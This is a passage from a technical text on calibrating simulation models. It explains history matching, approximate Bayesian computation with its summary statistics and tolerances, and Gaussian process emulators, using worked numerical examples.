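Fitting all 18 targets here means fitting them within the recognised errors, and one of those errors, the model discrepancy, was largely a guess. In the first two waves, Andrianakis and colleagues set its variance at 10 per cent of the variance of the simulator's output across the training runs. Later they also capped it relative to the measurement error. They describe the choice as illustrative and say that a full analysis would consult experts.

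The 10 per cent rule is convenient but hard to defend as a measure of discrepancy. If the modeller tries a wider range of parameter values, the output varies more and the rule gives a larger discrepancy, although the simulator describes Uganda no worse than before. The discrepancy also shrinks from wave to wave as the parameter ranges narrow, even though the simulator has not improved.

The galaxy study handled the problem more carefully by splitting the discrepancy into three parts. The first part arose because, for technical reasons, the team could not at first vary all 17 parameters together. They varied eight and treated the effect of the other nine as discrepancy, which they estimated from 1,000 additional runs. The second part came from not knowing how dark matter is arranged in the real universe, and they estimated this from simulator runs too. They needed expert judgement only for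 the third part, the structural faults of Galform.

That judgement still affected the scientific conclusion. Some astronomers had argued that no model in which small galaxies merge into larger ones could match all the main data sets at once. Vernon and colleagues found parameter values that did, which they attribute to a realistic allowance for structural error. The data sets are therefore compatible if the allowance is about right, but someone who thought Galform more accurate than the allowance implies could still argue that they conflict.

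Since the discrepancy is so uncertain, a modeller should start with the largest plausible value. They can easily reduce it at the end to see which remaining parameter values are then ruled out, but increasing it means starting again, because earlier waves have already discarded parameter values that the larger discrepancy would have kept. The Uganda team reduced each error in turn. Cutting run-to-run variation eliminated 55 per cent of the surviving region, while cutting the discrepancy by the same percentage eliminated only 11 per cent. In that study, run-to-run variation therefore limited what the data could rule out more than the guessed discrepancy did.

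### When no values survive

History matching sometimes rules out every parameter value. Salter, Williamson and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty quantification for computer models with spatial output using calibration-optimal bases*, call this the terminal case, in which the simulator cannot come close enough to the observations at any parameter value, even with a perfect emulator. The simulator may lack a mechanism or contain a coding error, or the modeller may have set the error variances too low.

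One more invented observation would make the region empty in the elite-share example. Suppose the elite share fell by 0.010 in another 20-year episode, also with a relative wage of 0.8. Wages are the simulator's only input, so it must predict the same change for both low-wage episodes. The best compromise is a change of zero, which misses each observation by five standard deviations, so history matching rules out every pair of parameter values.

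Andrianakis and colleagues suggest increasing the discrepancy until some parameter values are no longer ruled out, and judging the simulator by the size of the increase. Here the total standard deviation would have to rise from 0.002 to at least 0.0033. The simulator would then count as acceptable even though it predicts no change in two episodes, one where the elite share rose by a percentage point and one where it fell by the same amount. It would be better to conclude that something besides wages differed between the episodes, and to add it to the model.

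History matching can reject the whole simulator. This is a major advantage, because a posterior distribution has to add up to one and so always assigns probability to some values, even if none of them fits. Salter and colleagues show this with a one-parameter simulator that never comes near the observation. They repeatedly estimated the posterior, ran the simulator at its peak and updated the estimate. The peak was often sharp, but new runs kept moving it until it settled on the least bad value, where the simulator's output was still about 30 standard deviations from the observation.

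However, the remaining region can be empty even when acceptable parameter values exist. Climate models produce maps with thousands of grid cells, and statisticians usually compress them into a few typical patterns derived from the simulator's runs. If no combination of those patterns can reproduce the observed map, every parameter value seems unacceptable, even if one of them would match the map perfectly. Salter and colleagues found that the standard compression always produced an empty region for the atmosphere of a Canadian climate model. They provide a test for the problem and a way of choosing better patterns. As mogp-emulator's *Thread* notes, a simulator run that passes every cutoff proves that acceptable values exist.

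### Good values lost to a bad emulator

An inaccurate emulator does little harm if its stated uncertainty is large enough to reflect its error, but an overconfident one can eliminate part of the acceptable region without any sign of a mistake. Suppose the elite-share simulator were slow and an emulator predicted a rise of 0.018 for the pair m = 0.002 and w₀ = 1.0 in the low-wage episode, where the simulator's true output is 0.010. If the emulator's standard deviation is 0.001, the implausibility is 0.008 / √(0.002² + 0.001²), or 3.6, and the modeller discards a pair that fits this episode perfectly. If the standard deviation is 0.004, the implausibility is 1.8 and the modeller keeps the pair.

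Later waves cannot correct the mistake, because they sample only the surviving region. The main safeguard is to test each emulator on runs not used to fit it. The Uganda team reserved about 20 parameter sets per wave for this, and the galaxy team used 200 runs. Twenty points in a 22-dimensional space can reveal an emulator that is inaccurate everywhere, but they could easily miss one that is inaccurate only in a single corner. A further check is to run the simulator at a few of the discarded values, especially those whose implausibility is just above the cutoff.

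### Patterns that appear in the wrong place

Implausibility normally compares output and observations cell by cell or date by date, which can penalise a simulator for getting a pattern right in slightly the wrong place. *Feature calibration for computer models* (Xu, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an observed ocean current that fills the bottom row of a ten-by-ten grid. A simulation with no current is wrong in 10 cells, while one with the same current a row higher is wrong in 20, so the simulation without a current scores better.

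Their solution, kernel history matching, changes how the method measures distance. A kernel k is a function that takes two outputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The squared distance between a simulation f and the observations z becomes

k(z, z) + k(f, f) − 2k(f, z)

With a suitable kernel, two maps that share a feature can be close even if the feature is in different cells. Few modellers could write down such a kernel, so Xu and colleagues derive it from an expert's judgements. The expert sorts pictures of simulator runs into acceptable and unacceptable, and an algorithm looks for the kernel and cutoff that best reproduce the sorting.

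They tested this on the clouds in a French climate model, varying five parameters and using a much more detailed simulation as the target. In the first wave, the expert accepted 14 of 90 runs. These were quite different from the 14 runs numerically closest to the target, which supports the claim that the ordinary distance measured the wrong thing. The parameter space not yet ruled out was 57.8 per cent of the original after one wave, 28.4 per cent after two and 26.1 per cent after three.

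The drawback is that one person's visual judgement now defines what counts as a match. The expert could also change his standards as better runs appeared, and the fitted kernel changed considerably after the first wave. Having a second expert sort the same pictures would have shown how much the surviving region depends on who does the sorting, but the study used only one.

Historical data raise the same difficulty with dates. Suppose yearly records show a political crisis lasting ten years. A simulation that produces a crisis of the right length and severity, but ten years late, is wrong in 20 years, while a simulation with no crisis is wrong in only 10. For a single series like this, the modeller can often do without a kernel by using the length and peak of the crisis as targets, and its date as a separate target with a wider tolerance. Xu and colleagues object that such summaries can be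 hard to define and cannot fully capture a pattern that unfolds over space and time.

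## Approximate Bayesian computation: summary statistics and tolerances

Unlike history matching, approximate Bayesian computation assigns probabilities to parameter values. It produces a sample in which more probable values appear more often, so a forecaster in the elite-share example could state the probability that the share rises by more than three percentage points. But the analyst has to supply a prior for every parameter, and the resulting posterior is only approximate. The method comes from population genetics. Fearnhead and Prangle (2010), in *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, trace its first use to a 1999 study of human demographic history by Pritchard and colleagues.

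### The rejection algorithm

In the simplest version, the analyst has to:

1. draw a parameter value θ at random from the prior;
2. run the simulator once at θ;
3. reduce the simulated data to a few summary statistics s, such as totals or averages;
4. keep θ if the distance between s and the observed summaries s_obs is at most the tolerance ε, and discard it otherwise;
5. repeat until enough values have survived.

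The survivors are a sample from the distribution

p_ABC(θ) ∝ p(θ) × Pr(distance between s and s_obs ≤ ε, given θ)

The analyst draws values of θ from the prior p(θ) and keeps each one with the probability on the right, which takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' theorem. They don't have to calculate this probability, because running the simulator and checking the result keeps θ with exactly that probability.

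If the tolerance is zero and the analyst compares the full data, the accepted parameter values are draws from the exact posterior. Lintusaari and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial tuberculosis outbreak with 20 patients, where only the transmission rate was unknown. Of 20 million simulator runs, 40,000 (0.2 per cent) reproduced the data exactly, and a histogram of their transmission rates matched the true posterior very closely. Larger data sets almost never match exactly, and continuous measurements never do, so in practice the tolerance has to be above zero.

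In the elite-share example, the summaries are the changes in the two episodes. The distance is the square root of the sum of their squared implausibilities, using a standard deviation of 0.002. The last column shows the exact likelihood relative to the best pair, assuming normal errors.

| m | w₀ | Distance | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 3 | Tolerance 4 | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
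| 0.00144 | 1.077 | 0 | keep | keep | keep | 1 |
| 0.002 | 1.0 | 2.0 | discard | keep | keep | 0.14 |
| 0.0005 | 1.6 | 3.4 | discard | discard | keep | 0.003 |
| 0.004 | 0.9 | 9.2 | discard | discard | discard | below 10⁻¹⁸ |

With a tolerance of 4, the first three pairs are kept and given equal weight, although the third has about 1/300 of the likelihood of the first. Reducing the tolerance to 1 leaves only the first pair and rejects the second, which is still plausible.

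The table uses the predictions of the two formulas, which contain no randomness, so the tolerance takes the place of the error terms. *Asymptotics of ABC* (Fearnhead, 2017) cites a result by Wilkinson that accepting near misses is equivalent to exact inference for a model with an additional error, whose distribution has the shape of the acceptance rule. The acceptance rule used here implies that every combination of errors within the tolerance is equally likely and that larger errors never happen.

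Alternatively, the analyst can add random normal errors to every simulated outcome before comparing it with the data. With a tolerance of 1, the method then accepts the first pair 39 per cent of the time and the second 8 per cent, a ratio of 0.21, whereas the exact ratio is 0.14. With a tolerance of 3, it accepts them 99 and 79 per cent of the time, so it hardly distinguishes them. An analyst who has already put all the errors into the simulated data should therefore use as small a tolerance as the computing budget allows.

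### Three separate errors

The sample can differ from the true posterior because the summaries omit information, the tolerance is above zero, or there are too few simulations. The tuberculosis example shows all three.

Lintusaari and colleagues first summarised the outbreak by the number of distinct strains divided by the number of patients. With a tolerance of zero, the posterior looked no worse than with the full data. They then tried a measure of genetic diversity, one minus the sum of the strains' squared shares. This shifted the posterior towards higher transmission rates and widened it, even though the tolerance was still zero. Raising the tolerance made the posterior too wide with either summary. Finally, they cut the number of runs from 20 million to 100,000. Exact matching of the full data, which succeeds in about 200 of 100,000 runs, now approximated the posterior poorly, while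 the first summary still gave a good approximation.

More runs reduce the sampling error and make a smaller tolerance practical, but they cannot restore information that the summaries left out. For a fixed number of runs, lowering the tolerance reduces the error from accepting inexact matches but increases the sampling error. Fearnhead and Prangle show that the sampling variance of the estimated posterior mean is the posterior variance divided by the number of accepted values, so a tolerance that keeps a quarter as many values doubles the sampling error.

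### Why plain rejection overstates uncertainty

A tolerance above zero adds spurious uncertainty. Suppose there is one summary, its random error has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is flat. Accepting everything within ±ε adds a uniform error with variance ε²/3, so the posterior standard deviation is

√(1 + ε²/3)

This is 1.15 for a tolerance of 1 and 2 for a tolerance of 3, where the right answer is 1.

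Fearnhead reviews how approximate Bayesian computation behaves as the number of observations n grows. If the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as the noise in typical summaries, the average of the accepted parameter values can be as good an estimate as the true posterior mean given the summaries, but their spread remains too large. Shrinking the tolerance faster would correct the spread, but the share of runs accepted would then fall towards zero.

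Regression adjustment, which Beaumont, Zhang and Balding introduced in 2002, corrects the spread more cheaply. After running the rejection algorithm, the analyst fits a linear regression that predicts the surviving parameter values from their summaries, usually giving more weight to closer matches. Each value then moves to where the regression suggests it would have been if its summaries had matched exactly:

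θ* = θ − B(s − s_obs)

B contains the regression coefficients. In the elite-share example, suppose w₀ were known to be 1.077 and only the low-wage episode mattered. A run with m = 0.002 predicts a rise of 0.01385, which is 0.00385 too high. The predicted rise is 6.925 times m, so the regression coefficient is 1/6.925, or 0.144, and the adjustment lowers m by 0.00056 to 0.00144. Every other survivor also moves to 0.00144, because these predictions contain no random error. If they did, the adjusted values would still vary because of that error, but the adjustment would remove most of the extra spread caused by the tolerance.

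Fearnhead reports that with this correction, the posterior approaches the true posterior given the summaries even if the tolerance shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, as long as it shrinks faster than n^(−3/10). He recommends using the correction routinely. But these results describe the limit of abundant data, and a calibration against a handful of historical episodes is far from that limit.

The adjustment can also go wrong in ordinary use if the relation between parameters and summaries is not roughly linear near the observed data. It can also move values outside the prior, which *Estimating demographic parameters from large-scale population genomic data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* prevents by transforming the parameters first. For a coupling strength m that must be positive, the analyst can adjust log m and convert back. With many summaries, the errors in the fitted regression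 become large, and the adjusted posterior can be too narrow.

### Lowering the tolerance in stages

Plain rejection wastes most of its runs on parts of the prior that never come close to the data. Sequential versions use each round of survivors to decide where to look next. Simola, Cisewski-Kehe and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Approximate Bayesian Computation Tolerance Selection*, describe a widely used one, called population Monte Carlo and closely related to sequential Monte Carlo. The analyst has to:

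1. collect N survivors by plain rejection with a generous tolerance;
2. lower the tolerance;
3. pick one of the survivors at random, move it by a small random amount, and run the simulator there, repeating until N new values have passed the lower tolerance;
4. give each new value a weight equal to its prior density divided by the density with which step 3 proposed it;
5. return to step 2, picking survivors in proportion to their weights, until it is time to stop.

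The weights are essential because step 3 samples values near earlier survivors more often than the prior would. Without this correction, the final sample would count the same evidence repeatedly.

The user also has to decide how fast to lower the tolerance. Fixing the whole sequence in advance is difficult because few people know what distances their simulator will produce. A common alternative is to set each new tolerance at a quantile, such as the median, of the distances accepted in the previous round. Simola and colleagues let the quantile vary. After each round, they find the largest ratio of the new posterior density to the previous one, and the next quantile is one divided by that ratio. The tolerance therefore drops sharply while the posterior is still changing and only slightly once it has settled. The algorithm stops when the quantile exceeds 0.99.

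They tested this on a one-parameter problem with a known posterior. An earlier, fixed sequence of ten tolerances needed 1.42 million simulations, 1.09 million of them in the final step from 0.0064 to 0.0025. The adaptive version stopped at 0.035 after 81,230 simulations and came equally close to the true posterior, so the fixed sequence's final step had brought no improvement. *Adaptive approximate Bayesian computation for complex models* (2011) likewise reports that an adaptive sequence with a stopping rule needed significantly fewer runs than three earlier algorithms on an individual-based social model.

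A poorly chosen sequence of tolerances can also lead the algorithm to the wrong answer. In another of Simola and colleagues' tests, the correct parameter value was 3, but a wide range of values around 10 produced near misses at a distance of about 51, and only a narrow range around 3 came closer. After two rounds, the tolerance was 51.02 and most surviving values were near 10. Lowering it to 51.00 was enough to make values near 3 the majority, and the algorithm reached the correct answer after six rounds. Later rounds search around existing survivors, so they would have had little chance of finding values near 3 if the first round had included none. Simola and colleagues therefore drew 5,000 values from the prior and kept the best 1,000, though they point out that the right size for this first sample depends on the problem.

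A quantile rule also keeps some runs even when the simulator cannot reproduce the data. The analyst should therefore report the tolerance, in standard deviations if possible, along with the percentage of runs kept. Fearnhead notes that if the model is correct, the distances of the kept runs should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and that a distance that levels off above zero is a sign of model error.

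### Synthetic likelihood

Synthetic likelihood, which Wood proposed in 2010, dispenses with the tolerance by assuming that the summaries follow a normal distribution. At each parameter value, the analyst runs the simulator many times and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the simulated summaries. The log-likelihood of the observed summaries is then, up to a constant,

−½(s_obs − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s_obs − μ) − ½ log det Σ

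An ordinary sampling algorithm can use this value as if it were the true likelihood. In the elite-share example with normal errors added, many runs at m = 0.002 and w₀ = 1.0 would give average changes of 0.010 and −0.008, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The observed changes are 0 and 2 standard deviations from these averages, so the log-likelihood is 2 lower than for the best pair and the relative likelihood is e⁻², or 0.14, which agrees with the exact value in the table.

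The agreement is exact because the errors in the example are normal. Assuming normality is often reasonable for averages and totals, but it can fail badly for a simulator with tipping points. Suppose half the runs at some parameter value end in a political collapse with an elite share of 5 per cent, and the other half stay stable at 1 per cent. The fitted normal distribution would peak at 3 per cent, an outcome that never occurs. Rejection avoids this problem because it only counts the runs that land near the data. Synthetic likelihood also needs many runs at every parameter value tried. With ten summaries, the covariance matrix alone has 55 separate entries to estimate.

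### The cost of each additional summary

None of these improvements recovers information that the summaries omit. Adding summaries can supply some of it, but each one makes a close match rarer. If each of d independent summaries matches one time in ten, one run in 10^d is accepted, which is one in a hundred with two summaries and one in a million with six. Correlated summaries lower the acceptance rate less but, like overlapping patterns, also add less information.

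Fearnhead and Prangle derive the general rule that, for small tolerances, the acceptance rate is proportional to ε^d. Halving the tolerance with six summaries therefore cuts the number of survivors by a factor of 64. Prangle (2015), in *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, gives the resulting rate of convergence. With the best choice of tolerance, the mean squared error of an estimate falls in proportion to

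n^(−4/(d + 4))

where n is now the number of simulations. To cut the error to a tenth, an analyst needs about 32 times as many simulations with two summaries, 316 times as many with six, and a million times as many with twenty. The formula holds for large n and small tolerances, so these multiples are only a rough guide at the tolerances people can afford.

Approximate Bayesian computation usually works better with few summary statistics, whereas pattern-oriented modelling usually benefits from more patterns. A modeller can combine the two by condensing many patterns into a few numbers that retain most of the information about the parameters.

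### Sufficient statistics and subset selection

The ideal summary is a sufficient statistic, which gives the same posterior as the full data for any prior. Suppose the elite-share records were yearly, with independent normal errors of known, equal variance. Since the predicted change is the same every year within an episode, the two 20-year totals would be sufficient for m and w₀, and could replace the forty yearly numbers without changing the posterior. If wages varied from year to year, the totals would no longer be sufficient, because they would not show whether the elite share rose most in the years when wages were lowest.

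A classical theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, only one family of distributions has short sufficient statistics, and the likelihoods in that family are usually easy to compute. Models that need approximate Bayesian computation hardly ever have such statistics, so the analyst has to decide which losses of information are acceptable.

Subset selection searches a list of candidate summaries for the most informative combination. Joyce and Marjoram add candidates one at a time and keep those that noticeably change the posterior. Nunes and Balding first find the subset that gives the most concentrated posterior, measured by entropy. They use this subset to find simulated data sets close to the real one, and then choose the summaries that best recover the known parameters of those data sets.

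Choosing summary statistics only by how concentrated they make the posterior can mislead. *Minimising the Expected Posterior Entropy Yields Optimal Summary Statistics* (Hoffmann and Onnela, 2022) gives an example with four draws from a normal distribution with zero mean and unknown variance. The average squared value is a sufficient statistic for the variance. But for one possible data set, using it raises the entropy from 1.36 under the prior to 1.47, because the data are surprising and make the analyst less certain. An analyst who minimised entropy would therefore discard the sufficient statistic. With the paper's prior, the entropy rises in this way in about 30 per cent of simulated data sets. Averaging the entropy over many simulated data sets removes the problem.

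Prangle also describes taking summary statistics from a simpler model that has a tractable likelihood. For the elite-share simulator, an analyst might regress yearly changes in the elite share on wages, once for the real data and once for each run, and compare the fitted coefficients. The simpler model can be wrong, as long as its fitted coefficients change with the simulator's parameters of interest.

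### The semi-automatic method

Fearnhead and Prangle construct new summaries by regression instead of selecting from a list. They prove that if the goal is an accurate point estimate, as measured by squared error, the best summary is the posterior mean of each parameter. Nobody knows the posterior mean in advance, but simulations can estimate it. The analyst has to:

1. run a rough pilot calibration with hand-picked summaries to find the region containing most of the posterior;
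2. draw parameter values from the prior within that region, and simulate data for each;
3. regress each parameter on features of the simulated data, such as the candidate summaries and their squares;
4. use the fitted values as the new summaries in a final calibration restricted to the same region.

The regression produces one summary per parameter, however many features it uses. The restriction in step 4 is a safeguard, because the regression was fitted only to data from the pilot region, and a parameter value far from that region could happen to give the same fitted values as the real data.

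The method aims at good point estimates, so it does not guarantee an accurate account of the uncertainty. It can fail completely when quite different parameter values explain the data equally well. For example, the thrown ball can cover the same distance with a low or a high throw. From ground level in still air, and with a prior symmetrical around 45 degrees, the posterior mean is 45 degrees whatever the distance, so it carries no information about the throw. Hoffmann and Onnela give a similar example and note that such posteriors are not unusual. An analyst who suspects a ridge or several peaks should also keep some of the original summaries. Summaries that work well for estimating parameters can be very poor for choosing between models.

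### How the methods compare

In *A comparative review of dimension reduction methods in approximate Bayesian computation*, Blum, Nunes and colleagues tested the main methods on three problems: estimating mutation and recombination rates from DNA, how much drug resistance harms tuberculosis bacteria, and the number and size of flaws in steel. For each problem they ran a million simulations, kept the 1 per cent closest to the data, and measured how far the parameter values from those simulations were from the known true values in 100 artificial data sets. The table gives the average change in error compared with using all the summaries and no regression adjustment. All the methods shown include this adjustment.

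| Method | DNA (6 summaries) | Tuberculosis (11) | Steel (113) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | −5% | −5% | −40% | −17% |
| Joyce and Marjoram's subset | −3% | −6% | −16% | −8% |
| Subset chosen by information criteria (AIC or BIC) | −6% | −17% | −40% | −21% |
| Nunes and Balding's subset | −16% | −15% | −44% | −25% |
| Partial least squares | −10% | −8% | −19% | −12% |
| Semi-automatic | −6% | −12% | −58% | −25% |

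Information criteria score a set of summaries by how well it predicts the parameters, with a penalty for the number of summaries used. Partial least squares combines summaries into a few uncorrelated components that covary strongly with the parameters.

No method did best on every problem. The semi-automatic method did best on the steel problem, where it compressed 113 strongly related summaries into three, but it was unremarkable on the DNA problem. Nunes and Balding's method has the same average, but the comparison favours it because its second stage minimises the same error that Blum and colleagues used for scoring. It also needs a lot of computation, since even 11 candidate summaries have 2,047 possible subsets. With 113 candidates, the team could try only six subsets, so the steel results are weak evidence of what subset selection could achieve with a full search.

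Regression adjustment alone, with no selection of summaries, gave much of the benefit, and it takes little enough computation to try first. But it failed badly when some summaries nearly duplicated others. In almost 5 per cent of the tuberculosis simulations, its error was between 5 and 200 per cent larger than that of plain rejection. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, avoided these failures.

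A well-chosen single summary can also work better than the full set. Using only the number of distinct genotypes gave better estimates of the tuberculosis mutation rate than using all 11 summaries, with or without adjustment, but using all 11 was better for the transmission rate. A summary that is useful for one parameter may only add noise to the estimate of another.

### Checks on data with known parameters

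Because the simulator can generate artificial data, an analyst can test the whole procedure before applying it to real observations. In the basic check, the analyst chooses a parameter value, simulates a data set with it, calibrates the model to that data set as if it were real, and sees whether the posterior recovers the chosen value. A single success proves little, so the analyst should repeat the check with many values drawn from the prior.

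A coverage test uses these repetitions to check the stated uncertainty. If the procedure is sound, its 90 per cent intervals should contain the true value in about 90 per cent of the artificial data sets. With 100 data sets, a count from 84 to 96 is consistent with that. A much lower count means the posteriors are too narrow, perhaps because of a regression adjustment with too many summaries. A higher count suggests that the tolerance is too large.

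Fearnhead and Prangle show that standard approximate Bayesian computation does not pass this test in general, although it comes close when the tolerance is small. Their fix, called noisy ABC, adds a random error of the same size as the tolerance to the observed summaries before calibration. The acceptance rule already assumes such an error, and adding one makes the assumption true. However, the answer then depends partly on a random draw. They consider noisy ABC most useful for combining many data sets, because the small biases of the standard method can accumulate.

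Uninformative summaries can still give good coverage. Hoffmann and Onnela point out that throwing away all the data gives perfect coverage, because the posterior is then the prior. A coverage test should therefore be paired with a measure of accuracy, such as the average distance between the accepted parameter values and the true value. Neither check can detect that the simulator is wrong about the world, because both use artificial data generated by the simulator.

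### Summaries learned by neural networks

Recent work replaces the linear regression in the semi-automatic method with a neural network, which can take raw data as input. *Simulation-based inference of yeast centromeres* (2025) and *BlockFormer* (2026) do this for maps of how often different parts of a genome touch each other. They train a network on simulated maps to predict the parameters by minimizing squared error, then run ordinary rejection with the predictions as summaries. Candidate features no longer have to be listed by hand, but the network still estimates the posterior mean, so the method is still weak when the posterior has several peaks.

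Hoffmann and Onnela avoid that weakness by training two networks together. One compresses the data into a few numbers, and the other turns those numbers into a full posterior distribution. The networks are trained to give high probability to the true parameters, so the compressed numbers have to preserve information about every peak of the posterior. The analyst can then use these numbers as summaries in the rejection algorithm. The second network could also supply the posterior directly with fewer simulations, but without rejection's guarantee of convergence to the true posterior given the summaries as the tolerance falls to zero.

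Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, generalise this joint training and add a second stage for the observed data set. One option is to start several chains of further simulations from draws from the network's posterior. Each chain moves step by step among parameter values that pass the tolerance, and starting in several places helps the chains cover separate peaks. Li and Tang also prove, for two broad classes of model with independent observations, that the number of training simulations needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of observations, whereas it can grow far faster without low-dimensional summaries.

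Learned summaries depend on the prior used to generate their training data. Hoffmann and Onnela illustrate this with a parameter that controls the spread of the data when it is negative and the mean when it is positive. The sample variance is informative and the sample mean nearly useless under a prior concentrated on negative values, and the reverse is true under one concentrated on positive values. If experts later revise the prior for a coupling strength, the analyst may have to retrain the network.

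Training also takes many runs. Hoffmann and Onnela used a million simulated data sets for a benchmark with a single parameter. At an hour per run, simulating that many would take 114 years of computing.

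## Replacing a slow, random simulator with an emulator

An emulator is a statistical model fitted to a set of simulator runs, often a few hundred. According to *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package*, one prediction takes between a millionth and a hundredth of a second, whereas the simulators it replaces take seconds, hours or days. But the emulator adds its own error, which is harder to estimate if the simulator draws random numbers.

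### Choosing the runs

The runs should cover the parameter space evenly, and a regular grid is a poor way to do this. A three-by-three grid uses nine runs but tests only three values of each parameter, and a grid with three values for each of the Uganda HIV model's 22 parameters would need 31 billion runs. A Latin hypercube design divides each parameter's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and places one run in each interval, so nine runs test nine values of every parameter. Some of these designs still cover the space poorly (all the points could lie on a diagonal), so modellers usually pick one that keeps the closest points as far apart as possible.

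A common rule of thumb is ten parameter sets for each parameter. *Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* followed it, with 330 sets per wave for 33 parameters and another 165 for checking. If the simulator is random, the modeller also has to divide the available simulation runs between new parameter sets and replicates (repeated runs at the same set). Baker, Barbillon and colleagues (2020) say in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* that the best design is much less clear for random simulators than for those without randomness.

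### Gaussian process emulators

A Gaussian process treats the simulator's outputs at all parameter values as jointly normal random quantities. The modeller specifies their mean μ, their variance σ² and a covariance function, which states how closely the outputs at two parameter sets x and x′ are related. A common choice is

C(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σ (x_j − x′_j)² / θ_j)

Outputs at nearby parameter sets are strongly correlated, and θ_j determines how quickly the correlation falls as parameter j changes. This correlation function suits very smooth outputs, and the Matérn function is a common alternative for rougher ones.

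Let y be the outputs of the completed runs, K the matrix of covariances between those runs, and k the list of covariances between the new parameter set and each run. For a simulator without randomness,

predicted mean = μ + kᵀK⁻¹(y − μ)

predicted variance = σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k

The second formula does not include the outputs y, so once σ² and θ are fixed, the stated uncertainty depends only on the input values used for the runs.

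Two runs of the elite-share simulator are enough to show the calculation. Suppose only w₀ varies and m is always 0.0004/(w₀ − 0.8), so every pair lies on the low-wage ridge. The output is the predicted change in the high-wage episode, in percentage points. Runs at w₀ = 1.0 and w₀ = 1.4 give −0.80 and +0.16. Let μ = 0, σ = 1 and θ = 0.08. The correlation between the two runs is then exp(−0.4²/0.08), or 0.135, and the point halfway between them, w₀ = 1.2, has a correlation of 0.607 with each. Both runs get a weight of 0.607/1.135, or 0.534, so at w₀ = 1.2

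predicted mean = 0.534 × (−0.80 + 0.16) = −0.34

predicted variance = 1 − 2 × 0.534 × 0.607 = 0.35

The standard deviation is 0.59, and the true output is −0.08.

| w₀ | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | True output | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.73 | 0.46 | −2.24 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 (run) | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | – |
| 1.2 | −0.34 | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 (run) | +0.16 | 0 | +0.16 | – |
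| 1.6 | +0.16 | 0.79 | +0.28 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.40 | 0.4 |

The emulator has no uncertainty at the two runs, and its predictions return to its starting assumptions far from them. It fails at w₀ = 0.9, where the true output falls steeply. The covariance function is based on the assumption that the output is equally smooth everywhere. Baker and colleagues warn that this assumption, called stationarity, causes trouble when a simulator behaves very differently in one region.

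The choice of θ also matters. Raising it to 0.32 barely changes the prediction at w₀ = 1.2 (now −0.35) but cuts the standard deviation from 0.59 to 0.17. The error at w₀ = 0.9 grows to seven standard deviations. Modellers usually estimate θ from the runs and then treat it as known, which understates the uncertainty. *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev, 2020) instead averages over many plausible values of θ, so the variance includes the differences between the resulting predictions as well as the uncertainty within each one.

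### The Bayes linear version

A Bayes linear emulator uses the same two formulas but doesn't assume that anything is normally distributed. The modeller supplies only means, variances and covariances. In the two-run example it would give the same numbers, but without the normal distribution you can't turn them into exact probabilities. History matching doesn't need exact probabilities, because its cutoff of 3 does not assume normal errors.

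The hmer package builds each emulator from three parts:

f(x) = Σ β_j g_j(x) + u(x) + w(x)

The sum captures the overall trend with an ordinary regression on linear, squared and interaction terms. The term u(x) is a local departure from that trend, correlated between neighbouring parameter sets as in a Gaussian process. Far from any run, the emulator returns to the trend and not to a constant. w(x) covers the small effects of parameters that the regression leaves out. By default, the package treats the fitted regression as known and relies on u(x) to account for its errors. The modeller still has to choose or estimate a correlation length, so a Bayes linear emulator can be overconfident for the same reason as a Gaussian process.

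### Separating run-to-run variation from emulator uncertainty

For a random simulator, the modeller averages the replicates at each parameter set and adds the variance of that average to the diagonal of K. Suppose single runs in the two-run example have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the modeller makes four at each value of w₀, so each average has a standard deviation of 0.2. The emulator is then uncertain even at w₀ = 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for the simulator's mean output and 0.45 for a single new run. With 100 replicates, these would fall to 0.04 and 0.40. Real-world data correspond to a single run, so implausibility has to include both the emulator's variance for the mean and the variance between runs.

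The spread often differs across the parameter space (heteroskedasticity). Stochastic kriging estimates the variance at each parameter set from its replicates and fits a second Gaussian process to the logarithms of those variances. A newer method, hetGP, estimates the mean and the variance together. It also groups the replicates, so its computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct parameter sets rather than the cube of the number of runs. With 20 replicates per set, the calculation is about 8,000 times smaller.

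Baker and colleagues tested hetGP on a simulator of a lake where researchers mark 100 fish, release them and count how many they catch again. They made 20 runs at each of 20 population sizes and compared the results with 500 runs at each. An emulator with constant noise and hetGP both followed the average count well. The counts varied most when there were about 800 fish. The constant-noise emulator could not represent this peak in variance, and hetGP captured it only in part. Variances take more runs to learn than means do, so the HPV team began with 16 replicates per parameter set, when it only needed to discard very bad values, and later used 32 and then 50.

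### Simulators that can tip into either of two outcomes

A mean and a variance poorly describe outcomes that fall into two groups. In the earlier example of political collapse, half the runs end with an elite share of 5 per cent and half with 1 per cent, so the mean is 3 per cent and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. Suppose the observed share is 1 per cent, with a measurement error of 0.2 points, and the emulator predicts the mean perfectly.

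If the modeller leaves out run-to-run variation, the implausibility is 2/0.2, or 10, so the modeller discards a parameter value that produces the observed outcome in half of its runs. Including the variation lowers the implausibility to 1.0, and the modeller keeps the value. But an observed share of 3 per cent would then have an implausibility of zero, even though no run ends at 3 per cent.

Averaging can also hide the tipping point. As a coupling strength rises, the proportion of runs that collapse might increase steadily from none to all. The mean elite share would then climb smoothly from 1 to 5 per cent, even though every run either collapses or stays stable.

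The hmer paper suggests emulating stable and collapsed runs separately. The modeller sorts the runs into these two groups, fits one emulator to the probability of collapse and one to the output within each group, and compares the observation with the group it resembles. The modeller must also decide whether to keep a parameter value that matches history only once in a thousand runs, which the implausibility measure does not determine.

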